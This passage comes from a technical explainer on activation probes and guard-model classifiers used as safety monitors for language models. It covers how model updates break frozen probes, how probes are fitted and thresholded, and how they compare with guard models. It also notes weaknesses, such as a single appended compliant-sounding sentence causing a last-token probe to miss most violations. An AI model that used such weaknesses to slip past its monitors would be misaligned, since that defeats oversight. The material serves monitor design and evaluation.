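# Activation probes and input classifiers as safety monitors for fine-tuned language models

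## What the two monitors read and what fine-tuning changes

A safety monitor for a language model is a program that scores each prompt or response for likely harm and flags those that score too high. It runs alongside the model as a backup for when the model's own refusals fail. The two main designs are input classifiers and activation probes. An input classifier is a separate model that scores text without access to the monitored model's internals. If the classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model, it is usually called a guard model. An activation probe is a far smaller classifier, usually linear, that scores the monitored model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text.

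Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network compute. Guard models came later. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) turned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into a classifier of prompts and responses. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, compared the two designs directly and found that simple probes performed comparably to strong text classifiers and that the errors of the two were uncorrelated. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) described the research behind the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

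Builders normally test a monitor on one fixed model. There is fairly little direct evidence on what happens when that model changes. Most of it is in preprints from June to November 2026 on open-weight models, many with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Suppose a company runs a chat model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a harmful-request monitor in front of it. The company fine-tunes the model on medical text to answer clinicians better, and wants to know whether the monitor still works. This matters because the fine-tune may have weakened the model's own refusals. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to 15 models and had a GPT-5 judge mark the unsafe responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded unsafely to 1.6% of the queries, and its medical counterpart Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical to 61.2%. Another medical fine-tune of the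 same chat model did so for 4.8%. On a different test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a consistent improvement in safety for UltraMedical, while the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe got worse. The company therefore can't infer much from its training data being medical, and has to measure the effect of its own fine-tune.

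### One prompt through both monitors

A doctor might ask which infusion rates of fentanyl and midazolam depress breathing in intensive care, and how to prevent it. The question is benign, but Li and colleagues list one like it among those that Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model, wrongly blocked.

The guard model receives the question as text and scores it without using the medical model. In the format of Inan and colleagues, its input contains a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's, and the required output format. The guard's first output token (a token is a word or a piece of one) is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token is the score.

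The probe's path runs through the medical model itself. The model splits the question into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a recipe for the rest that is plain enough to follow by hand. Take the residual stream after one chosen layer. Average it over the last eight tokens of the prompt. From each of the 4,096 coordinates subtract that coordinate's mean over the training prompts, and divide by its standard deviation; this step is standardisation. Call the result x. The score is

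w·x + b

where w is a vector of 4,096 weights, the probe's direction, fitted on labelled prompts, and b is a single offset.

In a two-coordinate example with invented numbers, the doctor's question produces the raw activation (3.0, −1.0), and the training prompts have means (2.0, 0.0) and standard deviations (0.5, 2.0). Subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations gives x = (2.0, −0.5). With w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = −1.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.1. After the company fine-tunes the model, the same question produces (3.5, −1.0). The probe still uses the old means and standard deviations, so x becomes (3.0, −0.5) and the score rises to 0.7.

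The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of serving, whereas a second language model of similar capability could double it, as Kramár and colleagues point out. However, a company that only calls someone else's model through an interface can't read its activations, so its only option is an input classifier.

### The parts of a probe that an update can upset

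A frozen probe is carried over to the changed model without re-fitting. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) specify that the probe keeps the same weights and offset, standardisation statistics, layer and threshold, although none of these came from the changed model's activations. Any of these four, or the choice of tokens, can fail independently of the others.

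The best layer for a probe to read may change after fine-tuning, even when the old and new models' layers correspond. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) counts a change as an update only if it keeps the architecture and the tokeniser interface, so that layer 16 of the old model corresponds to layer 16 of the new one. The choice of layer is unstable even on a single model. When Tsatsos repeated the layer search for Llama-3.1-8B on eight overlapping parts of one dataset, the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23.

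Token pooling is the rule that turns one vector per token into one vector or score per prompt. Duan reads only the final token. Kramár and colleagues compare plain averages over the whole prompt with attention-weighted averages and with maxima, which keep a short harmful passage from disappearing in a long document. A pooling rule depends on the text around the user's words, which an update can change. Chat models wrap each message in a template of fixed markers and system text, and the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system block to that template. When Shire and Kim test chat models, they average over only the user's tokens, which keeps the template's tokens out of the average. The template still influences the average because the model processes the system text before the user's first word.

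Standardisation fails as it did in the invented example. If fine-tuning moves the mean of a coordinate, the probe still subtracts the old mean, which shifts every prompt's score by the same amount. If the spread of a coordinate changes, the scores stretch or shrink as well.

The direction w stops working when the update rotates the line from the benign prompts to the harmful ones, so that w no longer points along it. The probe's score changes only when activations move along w. If the doctor's question had moved from (3.0, −1.0) to (3.25, −3.0), a larger change than the one above, its score would have stayed at exactly −0.1. Measuring how far a model's activations have moved is therefore a poor substitute for scoring some prompts with the probe.

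### Ranking, threshold and operating point

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that score at or above its threshold, and its true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that do. The operating point is the pair of these rates at the threshold in use. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in some papers) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for one that ranks perfectly.

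This example uses four harmful prompts and five benign ones, including the doctor's question, which scores −0.1. The threshold is 0.5. The example assumes that fine-tuning raises every score by 0.8, as it did for the doctor's question.

| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2.0, −1.5, −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 2.0 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0.95 |
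| After | −1.2, −0.7, 0.0, 0.7, 1.4 | 1.0, 1.7, 2.2, 2.8 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 0.95 |

There are 20 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a benign one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of them both times, so the AUROC is 0.95 both times. AUROC uses no threshold, so it does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The doctor can notice the shift, though, because the monitor passed the question last month and blocks it now. Shire and Kim say that a monitor "fails closed" when its false-positive rate at least doubles, as it has here, and "fails open" when the rate falls to half or less.

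In practice, thresholds lie much further into the upper tail of benign scores. A common target is to flag 1% of benign prompts. If the owner uses 1,000 stored benign prompts to set the threshold, it lies near the tenth-highest score, so its position depends on a handful of unusual prompts.

Input classifiers also have operating points, which can differ widely. On the medical queries of Li and colleagues, Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 98.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 7.4% of 1,000 benign clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46.0% and blocked 0.2%. These results don't show which classifier ranks prompts better, because their trade-offs between misses and false alarms differ.

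### Kinds of update

The source model is the model on which the probe's builder first fitted the probe. It can be a pretrained base model, which only continues text, or a chat model. A variant is any model derived from the source model. These are the usual ways to make one.

| Kind of update | What it does to the model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Moves the weights so that the model imitates example responses |
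| Preference or reinforcement training | Moves the weights towards responses that a rater or a reward function favours |
| LoRA adapter | Leaves the original weights alone and adds small trained correction matrices |
| QLoRA | Trains such an adapter on a base whose weights take 4 bits each |
| Quantisation | Stores numbers at lower precision, for example 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, with little or no further training |
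| Distillation | Trains the model on outputs of a stronger one |
| New release | Replaces the weights, and sometimes the template, configuration or tokeniser |

The rows overlap. LoRA is a way to do supervised or preference training with fewer computing resources, and the distilled models that Tsatsos tested came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The company in the example may well train a QLoRA adapter on its medical text and quantise the result for serving.

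A LoRA adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. Duan uses rank 16, as do Shire and Kim. At that rank, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million entries gets a correction with about 131,000 trained numbers. The operator can keep the adapter attached, so that the server computes BA separately for each request, or merge it by adding BA into W once. Both methods give the same model up to rounding, so Duan tests both to check that any damage comes from the weights and not from how the server applies them.

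New releases are the messiest case because they can change more than the weights. Of the 18 numbered pairs of models that Shire and Kim compare, seven also differ in their configuration files, for instance in how the model encodes word positions or how much text it can take in. Mistral-7B-Instruct changed its tokeniser between versions 0.2 and 0.3, so the two versions can split the same sentence into different tokens. If a probe works poorly after such a release, the cause may be the new configuration or tokeniser rather than the new weights.

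### What can change and what cannot

A guard model's score for a text t depends on t and on the guard's own weights, categories and input format, but not on the monitored model. If the company doesn't change the guard, the doctor's question gets the same score before and after the medical fine-tune. The probe's score is w·x + b, where x depends on both t and the monitored model, so fine-tuning can change the score for the same question.

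The update can still make the classifier less effective, because two things around the fixed text can change.

Fine-tuning a model for a particular use can also change the traffic it receives. A medical assistant attracts medical questions, and a threshold that suited general chat may not suit them. Even a change between two pools of ordinary conversation can matter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of several monitors to flag 1% of benign prompts from one public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a second collection, although neither the monitors nor the model had changed. Changes in traffic affect probes as well as input classifiers, and probes are also affected by changes in the activations they read.

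Some guards also score the monitored model's response. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data, including general instruction sets and grade-school maths problems, weakened refusals. A guard that scores responses then receives different text for the same prompt, so its score for the exchange changes. A guard that scores only prompts will give the same prompt the same score, but its misses matter more because the fine-tuned model may answer harmful requests that the old model would have refused.

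The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Whether a request is harmful depends on its text, so updating the model doesn't change the answer, but it can change whether the model will respond unsafely. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains probes to predict unsafe responses. Each monitored model writes a completion, Llama-Guard-3-8B labels the exchange safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the model's activations. If fine-tuning changes the label for a given prompt, a prompt classifier that was right before will be wrong afterward, because its score stays the same.

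The probe's dependence on the model is also an advantage, because its owner can re-fit the probe on the medical model. A shipped guard, by contrast, is "a separate frozen network" (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*). A company could fine-tune an open-weight guard on medical text, but that means training another language model, whereas re-fitting the probe only means re-estimating one vector.

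### Three different moves

People use "transfer" for several operations that differ greatly in difficulty. In source-to-variant transfer, the simplest to describe, the company fits a probe on the chat model and applies it to that model's medical fine-tune. It needs variant-to-variant transfer when a newer medical fine-tune replaces the current one, or when it wants to reuse the medical model's probe on a legal fine-tune of the same chat model. Neither variant is the other's parent, but they share an origin, which gives some reason to hope that their coordinates still roughly correspond.

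A probe trained on one model family, meaning a set of models that share an architecture and a pretrained base, can't be expected to work on another. The activation vectors may differ in length, and a probe's weight vector can only be multiplied by activations of the same length. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 coordinates, so a probe trained on one will return a number on the other, but the models were trained separately, so coordinate 17 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. Moving to another family therefore requires either a translation between the two sets of activations or a new probe. The guard model needs neither because it reads only the text.

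## Fitting a probe from a few labelled examples

A new probe takes very little computing to fit, so its main cost is the labelled examples. The builder can fit one in five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that contrast in the property the monitor should detect.
2. Run the texts through the monitored model and store its activations.
3. Choose a token pooling rule and a layer.
4. Compute the direction.
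5. Set the threshold.

Steps 3 and 4 overlap in practice, because people usually choose a layer by fitting a direction at every layer and keeping the one whose direction ranks held-out examples best.

Sadhu and colleagues follow this procedure in their Internal Compliance Score, a probe for whether a text breaks a written rule, for instance on data protection or health records. They describe it as "calibrated from ten labelled pairs", which is very few, but those pairs are used only for step 4.

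### Choosing contrasting pairs

Suppose the company with the medical assistant wants to detect harmful requests. One pair of examples could be the doctor's question about fentanyl and midazolam, and a question about the same drugs from someone who wants to hurt a patient. Since both questions name the same drugs, the probe can't use the drug names to tell them apart. If all the harmful examples were about drugs and all the benign ones about cooking, the probe would partly learn to separate drugs from cooking.

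It is hard to keep words that give away the label out of training examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, the examples relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations first and write each one up in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words that occur in a text, to find and remove examples whose labels were given away by such words. Their probe still relied partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they deleted "emergency".

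OmniCompliance, the corpus that Sadhu and colleagues use, has a more obvious leak. Each case contains a rule, a scenario and an outcome, which may include a fine for the company. They deleted the outcome from every text, but AUROC only fell from 0.968 to 0.952, because the wording of the scenarios also reveals much of the answer. A bag-of-words classifier scores 0.896 on the same texts. The dataset is therefore easy, and a builder with a harder one will probably need more labels than the results below suggest.

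### The difference of means

Call the harmful examples class A and the benign ones class B, and let m_A and m_B be their mean activations. The probe needs a direction d, of length 1, along which the two classes get different scores. The gap between their average scores is d·(m_A − m_B). This is largest when d points the same way as m_A − m_B, so

d = (m_A − m_B) / ‖m_A − m_B‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The score of an activation x is its projection onto this direction, d·x. With equally many examples in each class, m_A − m_B is also the average of the differences within pairs, so anything that both texts of a pair share cancels out. That is the mathematical reason for using matched pairs.

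In a two-dimensional example, class A has activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has (0, 1) and (2, 3). The means are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is (2, −1). Dividing it by its length, √5 ≈ 2.236, gives d ≈ (0.894, −0.447).

| Activation | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | 1.34 |
| (4, 1) | A | 3.13 |
| (0, 1) | B | −0.45 |
| (2, 3) | B | 0.45 |
| (3, 2) | new | 1.79 |

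The average score is 2.24 for class A and 0 for class B, so the midpoint threshold is about 1.12. The new activation (3, 2) scores 3 × 0.894 − 2 × 0.447 ≈ 1.79, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it. With a midpoint threshold, the probe flags exactly the activations that are closer to m_A than to m_B, and (3, 2) is at distance 1 from m_A and 2 from m_B.

The method does not adjust for how noisy each direction is. If the second coordinate varied widely with the topic of the conversation, the probe would still give it a weight of −0.447, adding that noise to the score. Standardisation helps when individual coordinates have very different spreads, but not when many coordinates vary together.

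Sadhu and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a high score means that a text complies with the rules, whereas guard models normally give high scores to harmful text. Comparing the two without reversing one of the scores turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05. An automatic check caught one such inversion while Sadhu and colleagues were developing their score.

### Logistic regression and small neural networks

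Logistic regression finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a benign one. The sum is large when examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and an example far out on the right side adds almost nothing to it. Examples near the boundary therefore have the most influence on w, whereas every example counts equally towards a difference of means. The first term penalises large weights. This is regularisation, and a smaller C makes it stronger.

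A probe trained on few labels needs the penalty on large weights. Activations in Llama-3.2-1B, the main model Sadhu and colleagues use, have 2,048 dimensions. With only 20 examples in that many dimensions, some boundary almost always separates the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new ones, and without the penalty the weights would grow without limit.

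With strong regularisation (small C), logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. At w = 0 and b = 0, each example contributes ½yᵢxᵢ to the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w. For n examples per class, these contributions sum to (n/2)(m_A − m_B), so the solution is approximately w = C(n/2)(m_A − m_B).

This agrees with what Sadhu and colleagues measured. They had expected the difference of means to do better with very few labels, but a regularised logistic probe tied or beat it at every size they tried, from 2 to 200 pairs. At ten pairs, the logistic probe led by only 0.003 AUROC on average. The difference of means is still more convenient because it doesn't require running an optimiser or choosing the regularisation parameter C.

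Published values of C are a poor guide because the effect of C depends on the scale of the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that 0.001 worked best for raw activations of a ChatGPT-4o snapshot. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use 0.1 on standardised activations of three open-weight models. These two values aren't comparable, so a builder should choose C on held-out examples.

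A small neural network replaces the single direction with a function such as v·ReLU(Wx + c) + b, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It can draw a curved boundary, for instance around two separate clusters of harmful prompts. On OmniCompliance, a network with about 100,000 trained parameters reached 0.966 AUROC, a modest gain over the 0.952 that the difference of means reached on the same activations with roughly one-fiftieth as many parameters. Probes with more parameters normally need more labels.

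Training also produces different networks from different random starting points. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their Gemini probes from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which reduced test loss by a median of 0.003. Switching from a mean-pooled linear probe to the best design reduced test loss from 0.064 to 0.025, so when time is limited, it makes sense to compare designs before starting points.

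### Choosing the layer

Studies differ on which layer a probe should read. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by cross-validation. Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about 75% of the way through their model worked best. David and Fomin read a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle. These studies used different models and their probes detect different things, so the disagreement isn't surprising.

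Sadhu and colleagues fit a direction at each of 17 positions in the 1B model and keep the one with the highest AUROC on labelled examples set aside for this purpose. Using the same layer for all 20 regulatory domains lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. A company with several related monitors could therefore pool its labels to choose a single layer for all of them.

The search for a layer also inflates the result. Sadhu and colleagues put random directions through the same search, and these averaged 0.71 AUROC on test examples, although random directions contain no information from the labels. A random direction is rarely exactly perpendicular to the one that separates the classes, so at some layers it happens to rank the examples better than chance, and the search picks such a layer. The advantage carries over to the test examples because the two directions really do overlap. The probe's 0.952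 should therefore be compared with 0.71 rather than the usual 0.5.

Another of their results shows how much labels help in choosing the layer. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without any labels, scored 0.917 when labelled examples were used to choose the layer and 0.69 when it had to choose the layer itself.

More data doesn't necessarily remove the effect. On movie-review sentiment, random directions still scored 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks, so anyone who selects a layer should run random directions through their own search.

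### Choosing the tokens

Suppose a linear probe gives token t the score s_t = w·a_t, where a_t is the activation at that token, and the prompt has n tokens. These are the pooling rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared:

| Pooling rule | Score of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_n |
| Mean | The average of all s_t |
| Maximum | The highest s_t |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any T consecutive tokens |
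| Softmax | An average in which tokens with a higher s_t weigh more |
| Attention | An average in which a second learned vector sets the weights |

Studies disagree on the best way to aggregate across tokens. Sadhu and colleagues got the highest AUROC from the last token (0.952), followed by the maximum (0.885) and the mean over all tokens (0.853). Tillman and Mossing also found that averaging did much worse than the last token. But McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token did consistently poorly and that attention, softmax and the mean did best.

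The likely explanation is the position of the relevant text. A model's activation at the last token can draw on everything before it, but the most recent words affect it strongly. Sadhu and colleagues' texts end with the case the probe has to judge. When they put the rule last instead, AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence at the end made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while an opposing sentence at the beginning changed almost nothing. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, used conversations in which the stakes often depend on the whole exchange.

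A plain last-token probe is a risky choice for the medical assistant because users decide how their messages end. A probe that averages over the user's tokens is safer for short prompts and also suits a small set of labelled examples. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, attention and softmax probes needed about 100 training samples to outperform the mean probe.

Averaging token scores works poorly on long inputs because the harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 if the prompt has 100 tokens, but −0.975 if it has 10,000, which is almost the same as for a harmless document.

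Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts for training and tested the probes on long ones, which they built by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
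|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in windows, then the maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The linear probe with a running average shows the drawback of taking a maximum. Every additional token is another chance for a high score, so a long harmless document is more likely to trigger the probe. The probe selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed few of the long attacks and raised far fewer false alarms than the linear probe. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34% of long attacks, but this increased the training cost 22-fold.

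### Setting the threshold

The midpoint between the two class means is a sensible threshold if both classes have the same spread and both kinds of error are equally bad. Sadhu and colleagues found that the two classes' scores had different spreads. The two kinds of error are also rarely equally bad for a deployed monitor, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. They give a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to flagging a harmless question about cybersecurity.

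Ten benign examples are far too few to set the probe's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The builder can use stored traffic instead, as long as almost none of it is harmful, so setting the threshold requires no harmful examples.

The prompts should come from the traffic the monitor will see. Sadhu and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false positives in one regulatory domain and applied them in the others. The median false positive rate in the other domains was 7%, but the 95th percentile was 26 to 31%. Ranking was almost as accurate, with an AUROC of 0.943 instead of 0.952.

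### What "ten pairs" leaves out

Each domain of OmniCompliance has between 73 and 500 labelled pairs. Sadhu and colleagues use 40% to fit the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for testing. When they reduce the fitting set to ten pairs, they keep the layer and threshold sets, which hold roughly 15 to 100 labelled pairs each. In the largest domains, a "ten-pair" probe therefore uses about 210 labelled pairs before testing.

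The headline AUROC of 0.952 comes from the full 40%, about 30 to 200 pairs depending on the domain, rather than from ten pairs.

| Pairs used for the direction | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.939 |
| 20 | 0.947 |
| Full training slice | 0.952 |

The curve is still very flat. The choice of ten pairs makes little difference. Over 50 random draws per domain, the standard deviation of the AUROC averaged 0.014. One reason is that the 20 domains largely share a single direction. A direction fitted on pairs from all the domains together scored 0.953, no worse than a separate direction for each.

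Ten pairs are not enough for a probe that has to work on data unlike its training data. Sadhu and colleagues combined eleven datasets, including OmniCompliance, seven safety benchmarks, and professional questions in finance, law and medicine. They fitted one direction on ten datasets and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set.

| Pairs used for the direction | Mean AUROC on the unseen dataset |
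|---|---|
| 10 in total | 0.556 |
| 20 in total | 0.615 |
| 10 from each source, about 100 in total | 0.707 |
| All available training data | 0.728 |

With ten pairs, the probe performs close to chance. A realistic number for this use is 100 to 160 pairs, according to the paper. Even with the full pool, the probe scores well below the 0.849 achieved by fitting a direction on each dataset's own examples. For the medical assistant, a few labelled prompts from its own users are probably more useful than many from public benchmarks.

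### Adding a few target examples to synthetic data

McKenzie and colleagues first trained a probe on about 8,000 synthetic examples from GPT-4o. They then trained it for 20 more passes on a small number of examples from the data they would evaluate it on (target examples), half high-stakes and half low-stakes. In a post on the same work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.91 with synthetic data alone, 0.94 after adding 32 target examples and over 0.97 after adding 256.

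The synthetic data helped most when target examples were scarce, but it improved the probe even with 256 target examples. Mixing both sets from the start gave slightly worse results than training on the synthetic set first.

This seems the most practical method for a company that has few real harmful requests to label. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and evaluation data, so some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes". Its labels matched human labels 86.7% of the time. A high AUROC also hides weak performance at strict thresholds. The best probe trained on synthetic data alone caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

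### Asking the model before reading it

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask the monitored model the question before the probe reads its activations. Tillman and Mossing added an instruction after each passage, such as "answer yes or no, does this passage contain violence", and fitted the probe on the last token. They tested this on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of movie reviews. Probes fitted this way outperformed ordinary last-token probes, by the widest margin when there were few labels.

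A builder with no labels can use the model's yes-or-no answer directly. Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline, although every type of probe could outperform it with enough training data. Putting labelled examples into the prompt didn't help, and for harassment and violence it tended to make the answers worse.

Their version runs the passage through the model again in a new format, which takes more computation. David and Fomin instead append a suffix of about 29 tokens after the user's message, read the activations there, and then restore the model's stored state so that the reply is unaffected. They trained probes on 12 of 13 safety benchmarks and tested them on the remaining one.

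On Llama-3.1-8B, a suffix that asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 0.038 on average. A suffix that asked for a classification into "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 0.036. An instruction to read the message carefully did not improve the average. Classifying apparently matters more than the criterion, though naming the real classes improved detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe already had little room to improve, the malicious-or-benign suffix added only 0.006.

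David and Fomin used up to 2,000 prompts from each benchmark, so their study supports using a suffix on unfamiliar attacks but doesn't show that a suffix helps when labels are scarce. The evidence for that comes from Tillman and Mossing, who tested a single closed model. A suffix may also add another way for later fine-tuning to disrupt the probe, since the probe then depends on how the model responds to that instruction.

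### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Tillman and Mossing trained one with about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active per token. To build a probe, they take each feature's highest value over all tokens, keep the 1,000 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and fit a logistic regression to those.

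Taking a maximum makes sense because a feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, so a high value anywhere in the text suggests that the concept occurs there. Taking maxima of raw coordinates, which individually have no such meaning, made the probes worse.

The features beat a plain last-token probe on most of the tasks. The exception was movie-review sentiment with few labels, probably because most of the signal sits at the last token and the other tokens add noise. The benefit was less reliable on new kinds of data. Four tests measured how well the probes generalised between English and other languages or between single messages and conversations, and the feature-based probe did worse than the plain one in two of them. Combining the features with a task prompt worked little better than using either alone.

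A company that keeps changing its model would also have to maintain the autoencoder. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on the GPT-4o base model's activations over 136 billion tokens, then on the chat model's activations over another 7.7 billion before using it on the chat model. A task prompt needs no such training, so it is easier to try when labelled examples are scarce.

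## Comparing a probe with an input classifier on one model

The company with the medical assistant could fit a probe to its chat model or install a guard model that someone else has trained. Published comparisons disagree, largely because they give the monitors different advantages. The probe usually gets labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, while the guard comes with a threshold and a definition of harm that its makers chose for other data.

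### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison on one fixed model needs the following:

1. Both monitors score the same test texts against the same labels.
2. Both get the same number of labelled examples for setting a threshold.
3. The guard runs in its stronger mode, which may mean judging the text as a user's prompt or as a model's response.
4. A classifier that uses only word counts takes the same test, with the same training labels as the probe.
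5. At least one test set comes from a source that neither monitor's training data included.

A guard can judge a text as a prompt or as a response, and this mode can matter more than the choice of guard. Sadhu and colleagues ran four guards in both modes on regulatory cases and on TRIDENT, a set of professional questions in finance, law and medicine. On the finance questions, WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, had an AUROC of 0.512 when it judged the texts as prompts, which is close to guessing, and 0.874 when it judged them as responses. The wrong mode can also reverse a guard's ranking of the texts. WildGuard scored 0.255 on SORRY-Bench because the benchmark's labels record whether a response went along with a harmful request, while WildGuard's template is for classifying the request.

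The word-count classifier shows how much of the task a monitor could do without a language model. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts the words in a text, gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset, and passes the result to a logistic regression. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the comparison gives no evidence that activations add anything. On DynaBench, a set of transcripts labelled for policy violations, word counts reached 0.982 when Sadhu and colleagues trained and tested them on different parts of the test set, and the probe reached 0.784. The same kind of classifier was near chance on those transcripts when trained on DynaBench's separate training set, so the words that predicted the labels were specific to the test set. Of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined, four were so easy for word counts that they are of little use for evaluating any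 monitor.

### Regulatory cases with in-domain labels

Sadhu and colleagues use OmniCompliance without the outcomes in their main comparison, and the probe again uses activations from Llama-3.2-1B. They run all four guards in response mode, which was the stronger mode for each on this corpus. A general chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, also classifies each case without being given examples.

F1 in this table combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, with recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate:

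F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Monitor | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, threshold from ten pairs | F1, threshold from all available data | Violations caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 | 78.8% |
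| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 | 52.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 | 33.0% |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 | 45.9% |

At their shipped thresholds, the four guards have F1 scores of 0.09 to 0.27 because they rarely flag regulatory violations. Qwen3Guard caught only 8.1% of the violations, although 88.8% of its flags were correct. The probe's original threshold came from labelled compliance cases, so comparing the probe at that threshold with the guards at their shipped thresholds would break the second condition.

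Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raises the guards' F1 to between 0.54 and 0.77. Using all the available threshold data raises it to between 0.58 and 0.80, but one summary table in the paper wrongly gives this range as the ten-pair result. A threshold set from ten pairs is also noisy, and the chat model that acted as judge did worse with it than with no recalibration.

Even when recalibrated with all the threshold data, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier have a lower F1 than a monitor that flags everything, and WildGuard's is only slightly higher. Half of the cases are violations, so flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

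Recalibration cannot change AUROC, so the probe's lead in ranking remains. The lead is smaller against Latent Policy Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model built for this kind of task that takes a written policy as part of its input. It scored 0.943, which Sadhu and colleagues treat as a tie with the probe.

### How much of the lead comes from the labels

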